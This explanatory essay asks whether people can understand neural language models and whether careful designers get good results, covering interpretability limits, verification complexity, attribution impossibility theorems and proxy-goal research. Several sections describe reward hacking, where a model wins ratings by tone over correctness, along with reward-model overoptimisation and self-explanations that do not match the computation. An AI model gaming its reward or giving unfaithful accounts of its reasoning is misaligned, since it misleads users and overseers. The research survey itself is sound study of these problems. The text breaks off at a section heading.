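# Can people come to understand advanced AI, and do good intentions ensure good results?

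## What counts as understanding, and what counts as a good outcome

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Language models run chatbots and tools that write software or answer patients' questions. They are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple, connected numerical units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of the connections, so a company can have a model that works well before anyone knows how it works. Can people come to understand such systems, and soon enough for that to be useful? And if the designers mean well and take care, does that ensure good results? Both questions are hard to answer partly because "understand" and "good" each have several meanings.

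### How a language model comes about

A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. With that function, inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give an activation of 0.4. Each calculation is simple, but a large model has billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and the activations of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next.

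A language model first splits text into pieces called tokens, each with its own identification number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then adjusts that list based on the tokens around it. The list for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then only the sport if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

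Training starts from more or less random weights. The procedure feeds in a stretch of text and compares the network's prediction with the token that followed. The loss, a measure of the error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.25 means a loss of about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 1 a loss of zero. Calculus gives the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w, and the procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss: new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It then repeats this with the next stretch of text. After enough rounds the network can translate, summarise and answer questions, although nobody wrote rules for any of that. Keller and Eisenmann note that this breadth came as a surprise.

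A model trained only to predict the next token is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and suitable replies. Human raters then judge its answers, and a reward-based procedure adjusts the weights to make the kind of answers they preferred more likely. Some models are also trained to write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. Nobody puts a particular fact into a particular weight at any stage.

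### Why reading the numbers is not enough

Developers can print out every weight and activation in a model. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, imagines someone doing this and finding the value 0.42 at neuron 456. No one can interpret this value on its own, because any meaning it has depends on the thousands of numbers used to compute it and on what later layers do with it. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, look for larger units that are meaningful.

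Keller and Eisenmann frame the puzzle using the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that fully understanding an information-processing system means understanding the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical stuff that carries the procedure out. Nobody can work out what a finished language model will be able to do from what is known about these three things, even though all of them look settled. Engineers know the chips, the procedure is a series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the loss. The gap seems to lie in the procedure. "A series of matrix multiplications" describes a model that gives sound medical advice and one that gives terrible advice equally well, so it can't explain the difference between them.

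Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI capability will outrun research into how the models work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built". He explains that designers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the mechanisms emerge from those.

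Alan Turing described much the same situation in 1950, when hardly any learning machines existed. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil but could still predict its behaviour to some extent, whereas in ordinary computing the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing made this point to answer people who thought a machine can only do what its makers know how to order it to do, not as a warning.

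Ten years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that understanding might come too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make. But if a machine works much faster than its makers can think, they may understand what it did only long after it has finished the task, when their criticism can no longer change anything. He wanted understanding to develop "pari passu" (in step) with performance. His example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat its programmer.

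Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought Wiener's forecast had already come true. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) pointed to target-selection programs in the Vietnam War and to war games in the Pentagon. Teams had built these systems over many years, and most of the programmers had moved on by the time anyone used them, so no person or small group understood the whole. Decisions then followed rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could safely change those rules because a substantial modification was likely to break the system. He added that responsibility had evaporated. In a passage from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reproduced by the blogger Natalie, he rejected the belief that people can program only what they thoroughly understand, arguing that programming is usually experimental.

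Neural networks fit this picture only in part. Somebody presumably once understood each line of code in Weizenbaum's patchworks, but a trained network has no such lost understanding to recover. His point about systems that nobody can modify also applies poorly to networks, because developers change them all the time by training them further. However, developers often don't know what else changed besides the thing they meant to change.

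### Four grades of understanding

Rosenberg, a student of Weizenbaum's, denied in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that incomprehensibility is a property of a machine in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. So the question of whether anyone understands a given model is incomplete unless we specify what the understanding is for.

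Suppose a man tells a model that answers medical questions that he takes warfarin, a drug against blood clots, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The model warns him against it because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and tells him to ask his doctor about alternatives. This is good advice. What would it mean to understand the model that gave it?

The lowest grade of understanding is being able to predict behaviour. Doctors put thousands of questions to the model, mark the answers and form an expectation about the next one. Turing's teacher has this kind of understanding. It is very useful, but it has a statistical limit. If 10,000 test questions produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For a service that receives a million questions a day, that means up to 300 dangerous answers daily. This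 estimate holds only if patients ask the same sorts of questions as the testers. Demichelis stresses that a system can do very well on standardised tests and fail "in the wild", on combinations that are new to it.

Explaining one output, such as the warning this man got, is a different achievement. Some methods alter parts of the input and measure the effect. If the model recommends ibuprofen once the word "warfarin" is removed, that word made the difference. Demichelis calls this a local explanation, while a global explanation describes how the model works in general. Users can also ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is more output from the same network and may be a plausible story that doesn't match what the network computed. An explanation that does match is called faithful.

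Knowing the mechanism means knowing the computation that produces the answers. The network might combine something like "this drug thins the blood" with "that drug irritates the stomach", or the word "warfarin" might merely trigger a stock warning. Both mechanisms would produce the same good answer for the man with the sore knee, but they would give different answers if he used a brand name, took a newer anticoagulant, or asked about a harmless combination. Demichelis cites a well-known similar case, in which an image classifier's label "wolf" depended on snow because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict where the model will fail before anyone tests it there.

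The most demanding grade is a guarantee that no answer will recommend a dangerous dose, whatever question someone types. Testing can't provide this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different messages of 100 tokens. The guarantee requires a proof, which in turn requires an exact definition of "dangerous dose", and what is dangerous depends on the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines.

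Having one of these doesn't always mean having the others. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides on Weizenbaum's book, uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, to show that someone may know how a system works and still not know the reason for a particular move. A guarantee can also come without any insight into the network. For example, a short filter that deletes every numeral from the medical model's answers guarantees that no dose in figures reaches a patient, but it also makes the service much less useful.

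Demichelis doubts that complete understanding is possible, because an explanation has to contain less than the thing it explains, as a map contains less than the territory. That seems right, but it isn't enough to justify his pessimism. A road map that omits the trees can be entirely correct about the roads. An omission matters for safety only if the missing information would have changed the decision to use the model, and the argument about maps doesn't show whether any such information is missing. Rosenberg quotes a similar view from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, that total understanding is impossible and no test of understanding is absolutely reliable. The same page of the book is about how far one person can understand another, and people rely on each other without meeting that standard.

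People can also check a system without understanding much about how it works inside. Rosenberg's example is MACSYMA, a very large program for doing calculus. Its users could ignore the code because its answers were based on well-established mathematical theory, and they could test a suspicious result against that theory. A pharmacist could check the warning about warfarin in the same way, but the man with the sore knee, who is the one reading it, probably can't.

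### From intention to effect

The company behind the medical model may sincerely want its users to be healthier, but several steps lie between that intention and their health, and the designers can lose control of the result at each step.

The designers first have to write down what they want. The specification might call for answers that are accurate and cautious and that direct people to a hospital in an emergency. The designers may not have thought about the user who can't afford a doctor, for whom "ask your doctor" is no answer. They meant to help that person too, but the specification doesn't mention the case.

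Training can't use a document of this kind directly. It requires a number, so the company pays people to rate answers and trains the model to earn high ratings. The rating is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the real one. Raters notice a kind and confident tone at once, but they need expertise and time to spot a wrong dose. If the model learns to earn high ratings through its tone, researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. Ratings also convey little information. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

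Even a perfect rating scheme would not fully determine how the trained system behaves, because many different settings of the weights can score equally well on the training questions and differ on others, as with the wolves and the snow. The designers choose how to score the network, and training finds some network that scores well. Alignment usually means the degree to which a system pursues what its designers or users intend, and most of the problems so far are problems with alignment.

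Even if the model behaves exactly as its designers hoped, its effects in the world also depend on other people's decisions, which no amount of work on the weights can control. Some users will put off seeing a doctor because the answers are so good, and an insurer might cut its nurse-staffed telephone line.

Wiener recognized most of this in 1960. He described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. He also warned that a machine that learns strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. He concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interrupt in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful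 imitation of it".

The two questions are connected because designers who can see what a system is doing, and stop it, can recover from some mistakes about its purpose. Without that ability, they have to get the purpose right at the start. Wiener thought an off switch doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. He compared this situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles can't stand up because they can no longer sense where their limbs are.

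Good motives, careful design and good outcomes therefore need separate evidence. Internal documents, and the choices a company makes when safety costs money, are evidence of its motives. Whether the design was careful depends on what the designers could have known at the time and whether they looked. Judging outcomes means comparing what happened to the patients with what would have happened to them without the model. Any of these can be present without the others. A firm that cares only about lawsuits may build a safe product, a careful team may do harm through a drug interaction that no one had discovered yet, and a run of good results can be luck.

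One disaster produced by sincere and careful people is enough to refute the claim that good intentions ensure good results, but not the weaker claim that good intentions and care make good results more likely. Testing the weaker claim requires comparing their results with those of careless or indifferent designers, and such comparisons are much harder to find than stories of disaster.

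## Proofs about what can be explained and checked

Several mathematical results show limits on what anyone can explain or check about a neural network, but these limits depend on the proofs' assumptions and are easy to overstate. The broadest result is from Suzuki and Wang (2026), who proved in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that when the environment is complex, a model that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Their result resembles Demichelis's argument about maps and territories, but it includes an inequality that readers can test on examples.

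### Complexity as the length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Suzuki and Wang's example is "01" repeated a million times. One line of code prints this two-million-character string, so its complexity is tiny. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

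The theorem uses a conditional version, written C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input. Here x is the prompt and y is the true answer. If the prompt contains a long paragraph and an instruction to repeat it, C(y|x) is small. If the answer depends on facts that are not in the prompt, the program has to contain those facts. Switching programming languages changes the value by at most a constant.

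### The inequality and why it holds

Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the whole answer y. Its surprise at that answer is −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. This is the loss from training, measured in bits and added up over the answer. An explanation is completely faithful, in Suzuki and Wang's sense, if a fixed program can compute from it the model's probability for every possible answer, as precisely as anyone likes. If the explanation is ℓ bits long, then

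−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. In words, the surprise at the true answer, plus the length of the explanation, plus a small logarithmic term, is at least the answer's complexity given the prompt, up to a constant.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer y from x. The explanation yields the model's probabilities, so the program can divide a line from 0 to 1 among the possible answers, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. Binary digits then identify the stretch for y. A stretch of width 1/8 takes about 3 digits, and in general the number of digits is about the surprise in bits (Suzuki and Wang's construction needs at most four more). The program consists of the explanation, these digits and some fixed decoding software. It cannot be shorter than C(y|x),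 which is by definition the length of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the digits begin, and the constant accounts for the decoding software.

Suppose the true answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) must be at least 8,000, so the explanation's length ℓ must be at least about 7,974 bits, or roughly 1,139 characters at 7 bits each. For a better model, with a surprise of 500 bits, the minimum rises to about 9,474 bits, or 1,353 characters. Better performance therefore raises the minimum length of a complete explanation if the environment stays the same.

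### One answer, many answers and the inside of the model

The inequality isn't very restrictive when the answer is short. A program can always just contain the answer, so an answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length. The medical model's warning about ibuprofen might be 300 characters long, or 2,100 bits. However large the model is, the inequality doesn't require an explanation for that prompt to be much longer than 300 characters, which anyone can read. A completely faithful explanation may have to be longer, since it must also specify the probability of every other reply, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

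The reason an answer is complex also matters. Thousands of different poems would be good replies to a request for one, so even an excellent model gives each a low probability. This unpredictability, called surprise, may account for most of a poem's complexity. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge a version of this point. If they replace complexity with entropy, which is the average surprise of the best possible predictor, their inequality implies nothing about the length of the explanation. The original inequality is restrictive when there is one right answer that no short program could produce. Their example is a fixed string with no pattern. A model that has memorised the string predicts it with no surprise, so its explanation has to contain the string.

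Read this way, the theorem is less alarming than its title suggests. An explanation complete enough to replace the model has to contain the information in the model. But people can understand something without being able to reproduce all of it, as pharmacists can understand a reference book well without being able to recite it.

Suzuki and Wang observe that a global explanation, which covers every prompt, must be at least as long as the explanation for any single prompt, up to a constant. This adds little if all the answers are short. But the same proof applies to a whole batch of questions treated as one prompt, with the answers treated as one long answer, and then the bound grows with the total amount of knowledge. If the medical model has memorised doses for 5,000 drugs, and each dose takes 20 bits that nothing else predicts, a complete explanation needs around 100,000 bits, or about 14,300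 characters, which is several pages for the doses alone.

There is also an upper limit on the length of the shortest complete explanation, because a model's code and weights are themselves a completely faithful explanation, though not a readable one. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with a billion weights takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format, while a person reading day and night at an average speed gets through about 4 billion bits a year. The shortest complete explanation of a real model is smaller than its weights, but nobody knows by how much. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the claim that the environment is complex remains a hypothesis, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They support it by noting that text generation didn't work well until large models arrived. The hypothesis seems plausible, but failed attempts to find a short program don't prove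 that none exists.

The theorem also applies to the inside of the network if the activations count as part of the output. This makes the bound much more severe, since even a one-word answer then comes with a huge list of numbers. The activations follow from the prompt and the weights (and any random choices in the sampling), so for a given prompt their complexity can't greatly exceed the size of the weights, but it could be a large fraction of that size. But an explanation of this kind would have to reproduce every activation, including Demichelis's 0.42 at neuron 456, and few people who ask for an explanation want that much detail.

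Suzuki and Wang conclude that governments and companies should assume in their planning that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. This follows for explanations that must be short and for models that contain a lot of knowledge. It does not settle how much an explanation can leave out before it becomes useless, and they leave the measurement of partial faithfulness to future work.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

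Arguments about checking AI often rely on a result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. No algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "sometimes recommends a dangerous dose". For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and recommends a dangerous dose once P has finished. The new program recommends the dose only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P ever finishes. Turing had already proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every P.

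This proof relies on programs that might run forever. A language model with maximum input and output lengths always stops, and Suzuki and Wang note that practical models usually have a maximum output length. A model with both limits also has a finite number of possible inputs, so a checker could in principle go through all of them, though there are far too many to do this in practice. Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about one particular program.

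It becomes more relevant when a model can write programs and run them without a time limit, because a checker for the combined system would have to handle arbitrary programs. A time limit would make the question decidable again, but answering it might still take too much computation to be practical.

### The cost of checking every case

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied how hard verification is for networks of ReLUs. Verification means checking whether any input within a given range leads to a forbidden output. ReLUs, or rectified linear units, are neurons that output zero when their sum is negative, like the one in the earlier example. A unit is on when it passes its sum along and off when it outputs zero.

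If someone fixes in advance which units are on or off, the network reduces to additions and multiplications by constants. The question becomes a set of linear inequalities, which a standard method called simplex is very good at solving. But a network with n units has up to 2^n on/off patterns, and for 300 units that is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns may be impossible for any actual input, but a checker first has to rule them out.

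Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, it can check a suspicious input by running the network on it. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. The problem is NP-complete because ReLUs can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With formulas like this (and some extra care to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1), anyone can turn a logic puzzle into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Nobody has found a method that solves all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

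But Katz and colleagues also verified real networks in the same paper. The 45 networks came from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, and each had 300 ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any intruder nearby, and output advice on whether to turn. The team proved, among other things, that the networks never output the all-clear when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course.

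They could do this because their algorithm first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the on-off rule, and then repairs the units that break the rule. It doesn't have to go through the patterns one by one. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up paper, explains that bounds on the variables often show that a unit can only be on, or only be off. For example, if a unit's sum is 2a − b + 3, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between 2 and 5 and the unit is always on. Each unit settled this way halves the number of patterns. If 280 of the 300 units were settled, about a million patterns would remain, which a computer can handle.

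This is good evidence that NP-completeness doesn't rule out useful proofs, but weak evidence that anyone could do the same for a language model, which is much larger and uses operations besides ReLUs. The aircraft networks also have inputs with an exact physical meaning, so engineers can write "close and on a collision course" as inequalities, but nobody has such a formula for "dangerous medical advice".

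### Searching for circuits

Someone who wants to know the mechanism, rather than obtain a guarantee, might look for a circuit, a small set of connected neurons that carries out a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined how hard this search is in multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks that are also a component of language models. One problem they studied starts with a network, an input and a number u. The task is to find a set of at most u neurons that produces the network's output on that input when all the other neurons are removed, or report that no such set exists.

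A network of 300 neurons has 2^300 possible subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search are NP-hard, and some are probably harder still. A local circuit only has to match the network on known inputs, but a global one has to match it on every possible input, so checking even one candidate can require another search. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow. Many of the hard versions also stay hard when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

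Some less demanding requests are feasible, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit. This circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, but may also contain superfluous neurons. A researcher can find one by removing neurons in a fixed order. The full network shows the behaviour and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks it. By repeatedly halving the stretch in which this happens, the researcher can find such a neuron among 300 with about nine tests. The circuit may not be the smallest possible, but the researcher still learns where an intervention would change what the network does.

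All these hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis because so little is known about what makes real interpretability problems easy. They also argue that experience fits their results, since existing search methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that match the network on some inputs and fail on others. This is suggestive, but methods can disagree because they are crude or define the target differently, even when the underlying problem is easy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explores the more hopeful possibility of automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

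### Scores for the parts of an input

Many tools for explaining single outputs score each input feature's contribution instead of looking for circuits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies scoring methods with two properties that sound desirable, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both.

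Suppose a lender's model uses only the applicant's income. It gives one applicant a 60% chance of repaying, which is also its average estimate over the baseline. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be 60 − 60 = 0. The score can be zero whether the model's estimate rises or falls steeply with income around this applicant, because its estimates for much richer and much poorer people can keep the average at 60%. The applicant therefore can't learn from the score whether a higher income would help, though people might naturally take a zero to mean that income made no difference.

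Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this trick works for any complete and linear method if the class of models is moderately rich, as it is with ordinary neural networks. For any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. A test based on the score alone therefore cannot reliably distinguish, for example, models that rise from models that fall. In the worst case, its accuracy on rising models and its accuracy on falling models add up to at most 1, no better than a coin flip.

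The theorem doesn't settle whether the methods also fail on ordinary trained networks, which are not built to trick anyone, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, computed scores for 20 test examples, and then varied the features to see how the output actually changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Some simpler methods that look only at the neighbourhood of the example did better on tables, but on images they were no better than chance.

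Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival, but that inference isn't valid in general.

Their alternative is to change the input, as in the earlier test without the word "warfarin", and rerun the model as many times as necessary. This takes more computing time and requires a definite question, which may be an advantage. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. It proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed.

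### Choosing what to build and what to explain

Engineers can reply that they choose the design, so they can pick one that is easy to check instead of having to check an arbitrary network. They already do this with bridges and much of the software in aircraft. A small network could handle the critical decision, or a simple program could compare every dose in the medical model's answers with an approved table.

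This reply is strong, but a model that is easy to check for one purpose may be hard to explain for another. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares how hard it is, for several types of model, to find the smallest set of input features that settles the output whatever the other features are. This is easy for a perceptron, here a single neuron with a threshold, because one can rank the features by how much they could change the result and fix them in that order until the rest no longer matter. The task is NP-complete for decision trees, which many people regard as the standard example of a readable design, and harder still for networks with several layers. Decision trees are still easy to check in other ways, for example by following each branch to its end.

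Suzuki and Wang's theorem also limits partial explanations much less than full ones. Suppose the medical team only wants to explain when the model warns against ibuprofen, not how it words its answers. For this purpose, each answer carries at most one bit of information. If the model warns exactly when the patient takes a blood thinner or has a history of stomach bleeding, then that one sentence is a completely faithful explanation of this part of its behaviour across millions of prompts. No theorem shows whether the model follows such a simple rule.

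The weakness of both replies is that someone has to decide in advance what matters. A table of approved doses doesn't help a patient who reads reassuring advice and stays at home with a heart attack. A company that sells one model for medicine, law and programming has already turned down the small, narrow designs that are easiest to verify, presumably because customers want breadth. It could still add checks around the model for the failures it has thought of.

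## Proofs and measurements about incomplete goals

Designers who set a goal for an AI system have to decide in advance what matters, and even sincere and careful designers can leave something out. The developers of CFC refrigerants, for example, had no reason to consider the ozone layer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off than before it started. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

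### What the theorem assumes and proves

The model contains a person and a robot. The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The robot's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot maximizes that objective.

Suppose the company behind the medical model has 100 hours of expert time a week, which an automated planner allocates. Experts spend *a* hours making answers clearer and *b* hours checking doses. The value to patients is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The planner's goal includes only clarity. It starts from *a* = *b* = 20, with 60 hours unused and a value of 5.99. Using the idle hours to raise *a* to 80 increases the value to 7.38. After that, each extra hour on clarity has to come from checking. At *a* = 99 and *b* = 1 the value is 4.60, and at *a*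 = 99.99 and *b* = 0.01 it is about 0. The best division is 50 hours each, with a value of 7.82. Patients are worse off than at the start once *a* passes about 95.8, but the planner's score keeps rising.

The general proof uses the same idea. Among the feasible divisions worth at least 5.99, the highest a is 95.8. The planner can always get a little more a by giving up some b, so the highest proxy scores lie outside this set, and a planner that keeps increasing a has to leave it. The argument works for any level of value, however low, if the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact. This means roughly that no attribute can grow or shrink forever without making the state infeasible or bringing its value below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for their guarantee of harm. At least one unnamed attribute must also be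 able to fall far enough.

Both conditions can fail. If the law required five hours of dose checks, the planner would stop at a = 95 and b = 5, where the value is 6.16, still higher than at the start. If the value were a + b, moving an hour from one task to the other would never lower it.

The theorem also concerns goals that omit something completely, not goals that include everything but with the wrong weights. Suppose the planner maximises ln a + w ln b, where the correct w is 1. With w = 0.5, it chooses about 67 and 33 hours, worth 7.71, which is close to the best possible. With w = 0.01, it chooses about 99 and 1. The break-even weight is about 0.044. So a rough weight on a neglected value may prevent most of the damage, but a token weight won't.

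The model doesn't assume the person is careless or badly motivated. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare goals for AI with contracts between people, which usually can't cover every contingency either. Employees fill many of the gaps using law, custom and common sense, but the planner in the model is guided only by its score.

### Overoptimising a learned reward

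When developers train a language model to earn high ratings, the ratings usually come from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far.

Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of these labels, then optimised answers against the proxies and recorded the gold scores. They optimised either by best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is chosen, or by reinforcement learning,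 which changes the language model's weights.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The fitted curves for the gold score R, with the starting score set to zero, were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

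Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. β fell smoothly as reward models grew, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

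A score can fall from its peak and still be above its starting level. On the best-of-n curve, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the peak came at 150 answers, the score would return to its starting level at about 26 million, far more than anyone tested. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its start, so the gap between these two points is less reassuring there.

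Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because of answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, but a proxy that always scores longer answers higher will give high scores to rambling ones. The paper compares this with the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the errors and the true quality follow independent normal distributions with equal variance, half of any extra proxy score is real improvement, so true quality keeps rising.

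*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a rare answer can cause the trouble. A model gives a good answer (acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature. Only the bad answer has that feature, with a score of 1, so the proxy scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Average acceptability starts at 0.74, rises to 0.82 at λ = 0.1, and falls to 0.47 at λ = 0.02.

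How bad this gets depends on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They proved that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of errors. When large errors are common enough, a very high score is more likely to reflect a large error than an excellent answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of true quality and their tail is sufficiently heavy, the highest-scoring answers are in the limit no better on average than ordinary ones, and that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. They reached the same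 conclusions for light tails and found a heavy-tailed example in which overoptimisation still occurs. Nobody can tell which case applies to a particular reward model without studying its largest errors, which are rare by definition.

### More comparisons and repeated feedback

More human feedback can help repair an incomplete goal, but the returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a judge of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. In the paper's theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under the model's most favourable assumptions, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that maximum from about 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations of true quality.

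The measured peaks fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The practical advice is to let a model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the amount of feedback grows.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that the benefit should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds, using small models and a simulated judge. Overoptimisation shrank, especially when comparisons from every round were pooled, but a little remained under every design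 tested, and for most designs the gains diminished after the third round.

The effect also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model sizes.

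This is good evidence that overoptimisation is a general problem, but the gold-model experiments measure only the gap between a proxy and another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't measure the gap between raters' choices and what people want. For example, a rater who can't spot a wrong dose would approve it in every round.

### Changing the goal, doubting it, or stopping early

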